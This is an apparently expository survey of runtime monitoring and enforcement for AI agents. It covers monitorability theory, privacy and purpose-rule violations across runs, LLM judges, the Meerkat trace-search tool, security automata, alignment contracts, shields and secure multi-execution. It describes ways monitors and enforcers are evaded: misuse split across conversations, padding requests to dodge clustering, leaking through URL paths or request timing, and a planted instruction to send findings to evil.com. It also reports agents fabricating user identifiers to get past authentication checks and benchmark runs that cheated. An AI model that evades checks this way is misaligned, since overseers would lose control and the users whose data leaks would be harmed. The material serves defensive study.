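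Weak monitorability guarantees too little to be of much use. For example, the requirement "either the second event is a cancellation, or the assistant sends invitations infinitely often" is weakly monitorable. If the second event is a cancellation, the monitor reports that the run meets the requirement. After any other second event, it can never reach a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation leads to a verdict.

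A combination of weakly monitorable requirements may also not be weakly monitorable. Suppose the specification adds "either the second event is not a cancellation, or the assistant sends invitations infinitely often". Each line is weakly monitorable, but a run meets both exactly if it contains infinitely many invitations, and no monitor can decide that. Combining BLS monitorable requirements with "and", "or" and "not" always gives a BLS monitorable requirement, so an engineer can check a specification line by line if it has finitely many lines. "At least one invitation", "at least two invitations" and so on are each BLS monitorable, but the infinite list again requires infinitely many invitations.

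BLS monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. If an assistant always waits for approval, the monitor never reaches a final verdict on the approval requirement, so the lack of a reported violation shows only that none has happened yet.

### Building a monitor

An engineer can generate a monitor automatically from a temporal-logic formula. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes a construction with two finite-state machines that read the same events. One tracks whether the run can still meet the requirement, and the other tracks whether the run can still break it. The verdict is "broken" if the run can no longer meet the requirement, and "met" if the run can no longer break it.

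Another method, formula progression, rewrites the requirement after each event so that it describes what the rest of the run must do. For example, the requirement "the slot stays held until the user replies" stays the same while the assistant holds the slot and no reply has come. It becomes "true" if the user replies and "false" if the assistant releases the slot first. More complicated formulas can grow exponentially as the monitor rewrites them, so it has to simplify them along the way. Amjad and colleagues prove that the method gives exactly the right verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. A simplifier that uses less computation may deliver some verdicts late.

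Running a separate monitor for each requirement can also delay a verdict. In the agent systems that Allegrini and colleagues formalised, cancelling a sub-task during dispatch means that two of the requirements can no longer both be met. Separate monitors for the two still report "not yet known", while a monitor for the combined requirement reports the violation at once.

Bauer and colleagues proposed provisional verdicts for requirements that never get a final one, evaluating the run as if it had just ended. A monitor for the reply requirement then reports "presumably broken" while a request is waiting and "presumably met" when none is. The report can change with every event and gives no guarantee about the future. A deadline is more useful to an operator who wants to know about slow replies, because any wait that exceeds it is a definite violation.

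A monitor can also go wrong because its record of events is wrong. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies channels that lose, repeat, reorder or corrupt events, and mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. If a log swaps an approval with the invitation that followed it, a monitor for the approval requirement raises a false alarm. If the log loses an unapproved invitation, the monitor misses a violation. "Never p" is less fragile because reordering events can't create or hide an invitation, but the monitor still misses an invitation that the log loses.

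### Remembering and rerunning

When a requirement compares runs, the monitor observes a finite set of finite runs. This observation grows when an existing run continues or a new one begins. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) gives one definition of monitorability that covers both these observations and prefixes of a single run.

The monitor therefore has to remember earlier runs. Comparing every pair among 1,000 runs takes 499,500 comparisons, but some requirements need far fewer. For the assistant's privacy requirement, it is enough to keep a table that records each message, the free and busy slots, and the slots the assistant offered. The monitor reports a violation when the same message and the same free and busy slots lead to a different offer. Global robustness is harder to monitor because the monitor has to search for similar inputs, not just identical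 ones.

A bigger problem is that the right pair of runs may never occur. A colleague would have to send the same message about the same free slots twice, once when the user has a dentist's appointment and once when the user has a job interview. The monitor can instead rerun the assistant on the same message with a different reason in the calendar.

The verdicts a monitor can reach depend on how the requirement quantifies over runs. If it contains only "for every run", a monitor can report that the system breaks it, but never that the system meets it, unless every possible system does. If it contains only "there is a run", a monitor can confirm it but never refute it. For example, seeing one reply confirms that the host agent is able to reply to its user. For formulas that don't mix the two quantifiers, *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) proves that deciding whether a formula is monitorable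 is PSPACE-complete when runs arrive one after another, with no limit on their number. The question is therefore decidable but computationally hard in the worst case.

A monitor can give no verdict on most requirements that mix "for every" and "there is". One such requirement for the coin-tossing assistant is that for every run, there is a run in which the busy slot is a dentist's appointment and the colleague sees the same events. If the monitor has seen a job-interview run with no matching dentist run, it cannot report a violation, because the matching run might come later. If every run so far has a match, it cannot report success, because a later run might have none.

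### Observed and constructed runs

*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that reaches verdicts on some of these requirements by constructing runs as well as observing them. The specification includes a generator, a function that takes observed runs and returns the runs to compare them with.

Sometimes the constructed runs do not have to be runs of the system. Suppose several programs use a shared queue at the same time. A standard requirement called linearizability requires the results to be the same as if the programs had taken turns in some order. This is a "there is a run" requirement, but the run in which they take turns is imaginary. The observed run contains finitely many operations, so the monitor can try the possible orders and report a violation if none would produce the observed results.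 In an experiment with two programs adding numbers and two removing them, the check took about 2 seconds for a run of 800 events and 25 seconds for one of 2,400.

The dentist requirement is about runs that the assistant itself can produce, so a generator that poorly imitates the assistant leads to wrong verdicts. To report a violation reliably, the monitor needs a generator that covers every dentist run the assistant could produce, so that if none of them matches, the assistant has no matching run. It can rely on a match only if the generator never returns a run that the assistant could not produce. For an assistant built on a language model, the obvious generator reruns the assistant with a dentist's appointment in the calendar. This can find a match, but failing to find one after many attempts does not prove that none exists.

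Chalupa and colleagues tested generalized noninterference on 30 programs, with 200 observed runs of each. Their generator used symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths with unknowns in place of specific inputs. A monitor without the generator looked for the required third run only among the observed runs, so it wrongly reported violations when the program could produce that run but nobody had observed it. Adding the generator corrected several of these errors, though monitoring sometimes took longer. On one program, it corrected the verdict but increased the time from 8 seconds to 25.

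Generators also help with 2-safety requirements, even though a monitor could in principle detect a violation by waiting for two conflicting runs. In another experiment, a simulated robot travelled to a secret target on a grid, and an observer could see only which area of the grid it was in. Two trips with the same public instructions but different sequences of areas would violate the requirement. Without a generator, the monitor often needed hundreds of trips to observe such a pair, and when the instructions listed more than nine areas, it never found one before stopping at 2,048 trips. With a generator that sampled other trips with the same instructions, the monitor usually found a violation after one or two observed trips.

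### Why a single run cannot reveal a purpose violation

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violations of their purpose rule, under which disclosures may not depend on unauthorised context. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t, and imagine a system that can produce only t.
2. The rule compares t only with itself, so this system satisfies the rule.
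3. An alarm on t would therefore be a false alarm, and the monitor may not raise one.
4. Since t could be any run, the monitor never raises an alarm.

The proof holds however the monitor reaches its decisions and however much of the run it can observe, so a better language model or a more detailed log would not help.

However, the theorem uses a strict definition of a false alarm. Suppose the agent's log includes the sentence "I won't offer 11 because of the job interview". A person who read this would be right to object, but a system that could produce only this run would still satisfy the rule, so the objection is a false alarm under that definition. Monitors can still look for such clues if their operators accept some mistaken alarms, but they would miss an agent that leaks without leaving a clue.

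For agents that make random choices, Pandey and colleagues instead require that the probabilities of different disclosures not depend on the unauthorised context when the public inputs and authorised context are the same. A single run can't show whether an agent meets this requirement either, because a harmless agent and a leaky one can both produce the same run. Comparing many runs gives evidence but not certainty, because for any finite number of runs, some leaky agent would produce almost the same results as some harmless one.

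A survey of six existing protections for agents divided violations into eight classes. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the classes reliably, because the person sees only the current action. The two strongest systems, Fides and SAFEFLOW, label data and track the labels through the agent's work. They covered seven classes, though covering one of them caused some false alarms. None of the six covered the purpose rule, because none compares runs. The survey relies on published designs, so it shows what each system could catch at best and doesn't account for bugs in the code.

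### Nine judges

Pandey and colleagues then tested nine language models as monitors. The test cases were pairs of runs like the dentist and job-interview runs, in which a scheduling agent's offer depends on the hidden reason for a busy slot. Each model judged ten scenarios three times each, for a total of 30 trials per model.

In one condition, the judge received the agent's actions one at a time and decided whether to block each. In another, the same model received both runs together. Two controls checked whether the step-by-step judges were simply too strict or too lenient: a harmless pair in which the agent offered the same slot both times, and an obvious violation within one run, in which the agent forwarded information to an outsider.

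| What the judge saw | Trials in which it objected |
|---|---|
| A leaking pair, one action at a time | Eight judges: 0 of 30 each; Kimi-K2.6: 3 of 30 |
| A harmless pair, one action at a time | Seven judges: 0 of 30 each; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2 of 30; Kimi-K2.6: 1 of 30 |
| An obvious violation in one run | All nine judges: 30 of 30 each |
| A leaking pair, both runs together | Eight judges: 30 of 30 each; Llama-4-Maverick: 17 of 30 |

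The judges always blocked the obvious violation, so they were not too lenient in general. Kimi-K2.6's three objections to the leaking pairs probably don't show that it can detect leaks, because it also objected to a harmless pair. Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that a model can have all the information it needs and still miss a leak.

The experiment's reported controls do not include harmless pairs shown together, so a judge that objected to every pair would also score 30 out of 30 in the last row. The results show that comparing runs makes detection possible, but they do not measure how many false alarms it would cause.

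Pandey and colleagues also built the scheduling agent in LangGraph, a popular framework for agents, and added a guard that checked permissions, purpose labels, data sources and consent. The guard approved all three actions in both runs, although the agent offered different slots in each. A program that compared the two runs flagged the difference.

### A live agent and an audit

In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues tested whether agents actually leak, rather than whether monitors can detect a leak. They gave the model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had consented to only limited disclosure. Each disclosure was acceptable alone, but together they could exceed the limit, which would break a safety property.

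Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked whether each action fitted the task made no measurable difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total and blocked any action that would exceed the limit reduced violations to zero. It blocked nothing in 60 harmless runs or in 60 runs of a version of the task that gave the agent no reason to overshare. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

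This approach does not work for the purpose rule. The running total works because one run contains all the disclosures the guard has to add up, but a purpose violation depends on what the agent would have disclosed in a different run.

To look for purpose violations, Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 offline. They kept the free and busy slots the same and changed only the hidden reason. They fixed the procedure in advance and required the agent to share slots in most trials, so that it couldn't pass by refusing to answer. They found no leak in 80 trials, so the violation rate is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

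The researchers withdrew their first finding of a leak after reading the agent's answers, which offered identical slots in both conditions. The signal had been statistically significant and stable across random seeds, but the software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition because of its phrasing, and the policy concerned only the slots. It is important to specify which aspects of a disclosure matter, because software that counts too many mistakes harmless differences for leaks, and software that counts too few can miss real ones.

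The same audit included ten trials in which a document contained an instruction to forward information to an outsider, and ten in which the user had consented to share only a narrow range of times. The agent broke no rule in either set, but ten trials without a violation can rule out only violation rates above 26%.

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were synthetic, their formal models were small, and the nine judges reviewed prepared cases instead of working as agents. It remains unknown how often agents violate the purpose rule in realistic work with many tools. The theorem does not depend on these experiments.

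### Searching large collections of runs

The paired judges received only the two runs they needed. In practice, a few revealing runs may be hidden among thousands of ordinary ones. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meerkat, a tool for finding them.

One of their main test cases is misuse that an attacker spreads across conversations. To build ransomware, for example, an attacker might ask for a program that encrypts files in one conversation and a payment demand in another. Each request could have an innocent purpose. The requirement is that no set of answers, taken together, helps with a harmful task. Like the secret-sharing requirement, this is hypersafety, but it is not k-safety for any fixed k if attackers can split a task into any number of pieces.

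Meerkat takes a collection of runs and a requirement in plain English. It groups similar runs into clusters, and the clusters into larger ones. A language-model agent then explores the clusters, reads suspicious runs in detail and looks for sets of runs that together break the requirement. It scores each run by how likely it is to belong to such a set, and gives an overall verdict.

In the misuse tests, Stein and colleagues hid six pieces of a harmful task among 20 or 100 times as many harmless requests. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a method ranks all six pieces above everything else. A random ranking scores about 0.05 at the lower ratio and about 0.01 at the higher. The table compares Meerkat with a plain agent without clusters to guide it and with a monitor that judged each request separately.

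| Task and ratio of harmless to harmful requests | Model | Meerkat | Plain agent | One request at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, 20 to 1 | Qwen3.5 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.125 |
| Cyberattack, 20 to 1 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.445 | 0.842 | 0.199 |
| Cyberattack, 100 to 1 | Qwen3.5 | 0.098 | 0.456 | 0.011 |
| Cyberattack, 100 to 1 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.297 | 0.136 | Not reported |
| Biological, 20 to 1 | Qwen3.5 | 0.593 | 0.572 | 0.054 |
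| Biological, 20 to 1 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.100 | 0.050 | Not reported |
| Biological, 100 to 1 | Qwen3.5 | 0.142 | 0.138 | 0.012 |
| Biological, 100 to 1 | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.015 | 0.010 | Not reported |

Judging one request at a time worked far worse than Meerkat wherever there are results for both, and it did little better than chance when there were 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. The evidence that the clusters help is weaker. In Stein and colleagues' tables, the plain agent is well ahead of Meerkat in two of these eight comparisons, and a Bayesian monitor that also uses relations between runs beat Meerkat in two others. These results contradict their statement that Meerkat outperformed the alternatives in every setting.

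In the hardest cyberattack setting, the share of successful searches rose from 10% to 50% when GPT-5.4 used 13 times as many reasoning tokens, though there were only ten searches at each level. An attacker with access to the model that Meerkat uses to measure similarity can make harmful requests harder to detect. When Stein and colleagues added meaningless text to each harmful request so that the requests ended up in different clusters, average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01.

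Comparing runs should matter less when one run is enough to show a violation, and the results mostly support this. On TRACE, a collection of runs in which coding agents sometimes cheat on their tasks, a monitor that read one run at a time did about as well as Meerkat.

Meerkat was still useful for finding rare violations in real data. It searched 364 successful runs from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line agents. In nine confirmed runs, the entry's developers had given the agent answers in a file. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of all runs that mentioned such files with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place. On CyBench, a cybersecurity test, they found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times as much as earlier audits had reported.

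These searches examine activity that has already happened. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) presents a monitor that looks for patterns across groups of users while the system is running. The monitor also caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on several accounts. Its advantage shrank when there was a very large amount of harmless traffic.

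### The designer's choice

A designer who wants to detect violations of the purpose rule can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline or compare runs while the agent is in use. Pandey and colleagues derive these options from their theorem that a monitor examining one run at a time cannot catch violations without raising false alarms.

If false alarms are acceptable, a monitor could flag every disclosure the agent makes after reading unauthorised context. It would miss no violations, but if the scheduling assistant reads the whole calendar, the monitor would flag every offer the assistant makes. A language model that looks for suspicious clues would raise fewer alarms but miss more violations.

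An offline audit can use invented calendars, so it exposes no private data and delays no real user. But it covers only the situations the auditors thought of, and they have to repeat it whenever the developer changes the model. It also assumes that the model acts the same in an audit as in use.

Comparing runs during use covers the situations that actually arise. The operator can run the agent a second time with different unauthorised context before sending its answer. This roughly doubles the computation, and the second copy needs simulated tools so that the agent does not pay a bill or send an email twice. Comparing stored runs avoids the second copy, but the operator must keep records of many people's conversations. Stein and colleagues warn that someone could use such records to work out which requests came from the same person.

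The scheduling assistant is easy to run a second time, because choosing a few slots takes little computation and affects nobody until the offer is sent. An agent that works for a day and makes purchases is much harder to run twice, so its designer will probably have to rely on offline audits or accept false alarms.

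## Enforcing a requirement while the system runs

A monitor for the approval requirement raises an alarm when the assistant sends an unapproved invitation, but by then the invitation is in a colleague's inbox. An enforcer receives each action before it takes effect, so it can stop the invitation from going out. For this to work, the enforcer must recognise the violation before it happens and be able to prevent the event that would complete it.

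Runs can be finite here because the simplest thing an enforcer can do is stop the system, and a stopped run must also meet the requirement.

### Enforcers that can only halt the system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied enforcers that watch a single run and halt the system if its next step would break the requirement. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. He proved that such enforcers can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

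1. The enforcer observes one run and knows nothing about the system's other runs. It has to judge each run on its own, so the requirement must be a single-run requirement.
2. The enforcer doesn't know what the system will do next. If the run so far is unacceptable, the enforcer can't let the system continue in the hope of an improvement, because the system might stop there. An unacceptable finite run must therefore have no acceptable continuation.
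3. The enforcer can only step in after finitely many events. Every unacceptable infinite run must therefore have an unacceptable prefix.

Therefore, every run that breaks the requirement has a bad prefix, one that no continuation can repair, so the requirement is a safety property.

An enforcer that can only halt the assistant or let it continue cannot guarantee the reply requirement. While a colleague is waiting, the run is unacceptable if it ends there but acceptable if the answer comes next. Halting the assistant at that point prevents the answer, while letting it continue may leave the colleague waiting forever.

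Schneider describes these enforcers as security automata, which are state machines that lack a move wherever the system has to stop. Before each step, the enforcer looks up the current state and the step the system is about to take. If there is a move, the step goes ahead. If there is none, the enforcer halts the system. For one invitation, the approval requirement needs two states:

| State | The user approves the invitation | The assistant tries to send it | Anything else happens |
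|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved (start) | Go to "Approved" | No move: halt the assistant | Stay |
| Approved | Stay | Stay, and the invitation goes out | Stay |

The enforcer runs one copy of this automaton for each invitation. The table lets the assistant send an approved invitation any number of times. If each approval should cover only one sending, the move for sending should lead from "Approved" back to "Not approved". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) provides a language for such ordering rules, with predicates such as Before and After, and enforces them while a language model generates tool calls.

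The automaton can check only the events on its list. Schneider warns that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. For example, some calendar software sends an invitation automatically when someone adds a guest to an appointment, so an enforcer that watches only the "send" button would miss it. The assistant must also be unable to change the automaton's state, or it could approve its own invitations.

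Enforcers of this kind are easy to combine, because running several in a row enforces all their requirements. An enforcer for a stricter requirement also enforces every looser one, but it stops some runs that the looser one allows. Enforcers for AI agents usually refuse a single tool call and let the agent try something else. Schneider notes that this option does not make any more requirements enforceable.

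### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that an enforcer can enforce more than safety properties if it can hold actions back and insert actions of its own. The paper calls such an enforcer an edit automaton.

Researchers expect an enforcer to be sound, meaning that every run it outputs meets the requirement, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already meets the requirement. Without transparency, halting every system at the start would enforce any requirement that an empty run meets. Ligatti and colleagues proved that a sound and transparent enforcer that can only halt the system enforces exactly the safety properties that an empty run meets and that a program can check on finite runs. The proof assumes that the enforcer can stop any action.

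Suppose the scheduling assistant moves an appointment by deleting the old entry and then adding a new one. The requirement is that the matching new entry must directly follow every deletion. This isn't a safety property. A run that ends after the deletion breaks the requirement, because the appointment has vanished, but the same run becomes acceptable if the new entry follows. An enforcer that can only halt would have to stop at the deletion, so the assistant could never move anything. An edit automaton handles it like this:

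| What the assistant does | What the enforcer does | Calendar afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes Tuesday's dentist appointment | Holds the deletion back and reports success | Dentist on Tuesday, lunch on Friday |
| Adds the dentist appointment on Wednesday | Carries out the deletion and then the addition | Dentist on Wednesday, lunch on Friday |
| Deletes Friday's lunch | Holds the deletion back and reports success | Dentist on Wednesday, lunch on Friday |
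| Crashes | Nothing | Dentist on Wednesday, lunch on Friday |

Only complete moves reach the calendar. Databases protect transactions in the same way.

In general, the enforcer releases what it has held back whenever the result would be acceptable if the run ended there. This works for renewal properties, in which an infinite run is acceptable if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes are. All safety properties and some liveness properties are renewal properties. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of requiring a program that does anything to eventually perform an audit. The enforcer holds everything back until the program performs the audit. It doesn't make the audit happen, so a program that never performs one has no effect.

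The reply requirement is not a renewal property. Suppose a new request always arrives before the assistant has answered the last one:

*request 1 → request 2 → answer 1 → request 3 → answer 2 → request 4 → answer 3 → …*

A run is acceptable if every request gets an answer, even if some request is waiting at every point after the start. On such a run, an enforcer that released answers only when no request was waiting would never release any. Ligatti and colleagues found the same pattern with programs that open and close shared resources.

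An enforcer that holds an action back also has to pretend that the action has happened. After reporting that it has deleted the dentist appointment, it has to show the assistant a calendar without that appointment. This works for a calendar, but not for an email whose reply determines what the assistant does next. The enforcer has to send the email to get the reply, and it can't recall the email later. The enforcer is also limited in which actions it can insert. For example, it can't make a payment from a bank account without the account's credentials.

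### Events that nobody can block

"The assistant answers every request within an hour" is a safety property, but no enforcer can guarantee it by blocking actions. The violation occurs when the hour ends, and an enforcer can't stop time. Schneider noticed this problem and pointed out that an enforcer can impose a limit measured in the program's own steps, because halting the program also stops the count.

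Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, worked out exactly which requirements this affects. They divide events into those an enforcer can prevent and those it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. They compare two requirements:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

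To enforce the rule about logins, the enforcer observes the failure, counts the ticks and refuses any login that comes too early. Under the rule about deliveries, however, a run is still acceptable after a request and three ticks, so the enforcer doesn't intervene. If the next event is a fourth tick, the run breaks the rule and the enforcer can't prevent it.

Basin and colleagues proved that blocking can enforce a requirement if and only if three conditions hold. An empty run must meet the requirement, a program must be able to decide which finite sequences begin an acceptable run, and every run that breaks the requirement must have a bad prefix that ends with a preventable event. Checking these conditions is PSPACE-complete for requirements written as finite-state machines, but much easier if the machine is deterministic. In that case, an engineer looks for a state that the system can reach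 without breaking the requirement and from which an unpreventable event breaks it. If there is such a state, blocking cannot enforce the requirement.

For requirements on agents, the answer depends on who or what causes the last event:

| Requirement | Event that completes a violation | Can blocking enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No invitation before approval | The assistant sends an invitation | Yes |
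| Spending stays within the budget, and only the agent makes payments | The agent makes a payment | Yes |
| Spending stays within the budget, and suppliers can charge the account | A supplier makes a charge | No |
| An answer to every request within an hour | The hour ends | No |
| No action more than ten seconds after a stop command | The system acts | Yes |

An enforcer can make a system stop by a deadline, but it can't make the system finish a task by one. This favours Davidad's shutdown timer, because an enforcer can refuse every action after the time limit, though it must also be able to interrupt an action already under way.

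### Alignment contracts

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents that look for weaknesses in computer systems. These agents are supposed to attack systems, but only those whose owners have agreed. In the paper's example, a client lets a security firm test the subdomains of example.com. The agent may make only GET and HEAD requests, which normally just fetch information from a website, and at most 10,000 of them. It may not touch local files or start programs, and it may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

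A contract turns these terms into five checks on every action the agent proposes:

1. *Scope:* the target is one the operator has authorised.
2. *Permission:* the contract allows this kind of action.
3. *Prohibition:* the contract does not forbid the action. A prohibition overrides a permission.
4. *Budget:* the cost of the action plus the costs of all earlier actions stays within the limit.
5. *Disclosure:* any information the action is declared to send goes to an authorised destination.

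The enforcer lets an action through if it passes all five checks and otherwise blocks it. It keeps a running total of the requests it has allowed and blocks any that would take the total above 10,000. The guard that stopped oversharing in Pandey and colleagues' experiment also kept a running total.

In one run, the agent requests a page from api.example.com, which is within scope, but the server redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The enforcer blocks the redirected request because the new address belongs to a different domain. It also blocks an attack on the login page because the attack uses a POST request. Finally, the agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send its findings to evil.com. If the agent obeys, the enforcer blocks that request too.

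David and colleagues prove that this always works:

*For every finite sequence of proposed actions, the actions that the enforcer lets through satisfy the contract.*

The proof is by induction on the number of proposals. If there are none, nothing can violate the contract. Suppose the actions so far satisfy it. If the enforcer blocks the next proposal, nothing changes. If the enforcer lets it through, the action has passed all five checks against the earlier actions, which is all the contract requires. David and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its proposals, so the theorem holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

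The proof is short because the enforcer checks exactly the condition in the contract. Making sure that the real system matches the theorem is harder. Under what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption, the enforcer must receive a correct description of every effect before it happens, and the effect must not happen if the enforcer rejects it. This can fail with encrypted web traffic. An enforcer inside the operating system can tell which server the agent is contacting, but not whether the encrypted request is GET or POST. The enforcer therefore has to check requests before encryption, for example in the tool that the agent uses to make them. If the agent acquires another tool that opens its own connections, the theorem no longer applies.

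Even with complete coverage, the guarantee has gaps. The enforcer doesn't read the contents of requests, and its description of a web request leaves out the part of the address after the server's name. An agent could write its findings in that part of the address and send them to a server within scope, which would leak them if an attacker had taken over that server. The agent could also encode information in the delays between requests, since the contract has no rules about timing. The contract can't require the agent to find a vulnerability eventually, because that is a liveness property and this enforcer can only allow or block actions. David and colleagues develop the theory but do not report tests of a working enforcer.

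Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested an enforcer that checks each tool call just before it runs. They explain that vetting a tool in advance may not be enough, because two email tools can have identical code but different written instructions for the model, one to fill in a template and the other to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who checks only the code can't tell them apart. An enforcer that runs just before the email is sent has access to the actual message and the user's request.

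On eight benchmarks with three families of models, PACE allowed fewer successful attacks than any other defence in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the fewest in 14. The agents' scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most three points. But Li and colleagues' strongest guarantees apply to a stricter version of PACE than the one they tested. The tested version can restore a call that one of its checks blocked, or repair a call without rechecking it, and either can invalidate those guarantees.

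### Fallback actions and shields

An enforcer that halts a system can make it useless. Removing runs can't break a single-run requirement, but halting replaces a run with a shorter one, which the system might never have produced by itself. If the assistant was about to answer a colleague, the shorter run breaks the reply requirement. Halting can't break a safety property, because cutting a run short can't create a bad prefix.

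Refusing one action instead of halting the agent helps only if the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue. An assistant that keeps trying to send the same unapproved invitation makes no more progress than one that has been halted. Agents may also look for a way around the enforcer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a model that made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes when the direct one was blocked. The survey calls runtime methods the most practical protection for agents, but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a few steps ahead.

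*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking an action can raise an agent's success rate when the action would have silently corrupted data and made the task impossible to complete.

A shield is an enforcer that blocks unsafe actions and steers the system towards safe ones. Researchers developed shields for reinforcement learning, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two kinds. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the options before the agent chooses, while a post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. In both cases, a program works out in advance which actions are safe enough, using a model of the agent's surroundings and a limit on acceptable risk.

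A shield has to look further ahead than the next action. Suppose an agent has a budget of $500 and tries to take out a subscription that costs $300 a month and renews automatically. The first payment is within the budget, but the renewal would bring the total to $600, and the shield can't block it because the supplier makes the charge, not the agent. If the shield can only block the agent's actions, it has to refuse the subscription, even though the agent might have cancelled in time. If it can also cancel subscriptions, it can allow this one and cancel it shortly before the renewal if the agent hasn't done so.

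The cancellation is a fallback action. For the guarantee to hold, every state that the shield lets the system enter must have an available fallback that takes effect before any unpreventable event can complete a violation. The fallback must also lead to a state in which a safe action is again available. The permitted states then form an inductive invariant, meaning that the system starts in one of them and the shield can always keep it among them, whichever unpreventable events occur. If the supplier's website might be down on the last day, the shield should cancel earlier.

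In some states, no action is safe enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* calls these states dangerous, and its pre-shield then offers the least unsafe actions. This is a sensible way to reduce the damage, but the system may still exceed the risk limit.

The simplest fallback is to halt. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) requires halting to be possible in every state, so a shield that permits nothing else always passes the safety check. The paper calls that shield "safe and useless" and looks for one that forbids as little as possible. Its method forbids one action at a time, starting with the one whose removal reduces risk the most relative to the autonomy lost. The loss is measured by how often an agent pursuing the task would use the action, so the method first removes risky actions that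 the task doesn't need. The method stops when an upper bound on the risk is low enough.

This approach works only where halting is harmless. A web agent can usually stop between two requests, but an infusion pump that stops may kill the patient. A better fallback for the pump might be to continue at a dose a doctor has set in advance and call a nurse.

Inserting actions also lets an enforcer meet deadlines that it can't meet by blocking actions. If the assistant hasn't answered a request after 50 minutes, the enforcer can send a standard message that lists the free slots. This meets the one-hour deadline if the enforcer can rely on the email system and a standard message counts as an answer under the specification. It also makes the enforcer somewhat less transparent, since the assistant might have sent a better answer after 55 minutes.

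*MENTOR* (2026) presents a shield that tracks an agent's open duties and prevents the agent from ending the task until it has fulfilled them. The shield enforces the safety property "the agent never ends the task with a duty open". It doesn't enforce liveness, because an agent that works forever without fulfilling its duties still satisfies this property.

### One copy for each level of access

None of these enforcers can enforce the privacy requirement exactly, because each observes only one run and the requirement compares two. Li and colleagues use noninterference as a standard for comparison and do not claim that PACE achieves it. PACE searches outgoing calls for protected information, including some encoded forms, but misses paraphrases and translations.

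Devriese and Piessens (2010), in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, found a way to enforce noninterference by running a program several times, once for each level of access. With two levels, public and secret, the rules are:

- The public copy receives the public inputs and a default value in place of every secret input. Only this copy can produce public outputs.
- The secret copy receives all the inputs. Only this copy can produce secret outputs.

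Their example is a script in an email website that reads the user's message and puts the text into the address of an image on an outside server. Loading the image sends the message to that server. Under secure multi-execution, the public copy of the script receives the value "undefined" instead of the message, so none of the message reaches the server. The secret copy receives the message but can't load the image.

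Secure multi-execution runs a second copy of the program with different inputs. The copy that produces public outputs never receives secrets, so those outputs can't depend on them. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers enforcers that only watch one run. Devriese and Piessens proved that the method doesn't change the outputs of a program that finishes and already leaks nothing, even through whether it finishes.

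For the scheduling assistant, the public copy would receive the colleague's message and the free and busy slots, and would write the offer. The secret copy would receive the whole calendar and remind the user about the dentist. This enforces the privacy requirement, and the same method can enforce Pandey and colleagues' purpose rule if the copy that makes a disclosure receives only the public inputs and the authorised view of the context. The assistant's privacy proof relied on a similar separation within a single copy, which the developer had to design into the code. Secure multi-execution can add the separation to a program whose code mixes public and secret information.

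Devriese and Piessens measured the costs with two levels, using seven standard JavaScript benchmarks and one of their own on a computer with two processor cores:

| How the copies run | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One after the other | At least double on most benchmarks | Little change |
| In parallel | 2% to 25% more on most benchmarks | 50% to 100% more |

The exception was their own benchmark, which spent much of its time waiting for inputs and outputs. It ran faster in parallel than the original program because the two copies could wait at the same time.

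The computation required grows with the number of levels. If the user's partner is allowed to know about medical appointments and the user's boss is allowed to know about work meetings, each needs a separate copy of the assistant. Three categories of information that the user can share independently give eight possible combinations, which can require up to eight copies. If the assistant is built on a language model, each copy adds another set of calls to the model.

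The copies also have to be coordinated. If a program asks the user "Are you sure?", two copies would ask twice. Devriese and Piessens let the public copy ask and make the secret copy wait for the answer. In a program that leaks, the secret copy may reach a question that the public copy never asks, and then it waits forever. The public copy must never wait for the secret one, because the delays could reveal something about the secrets.

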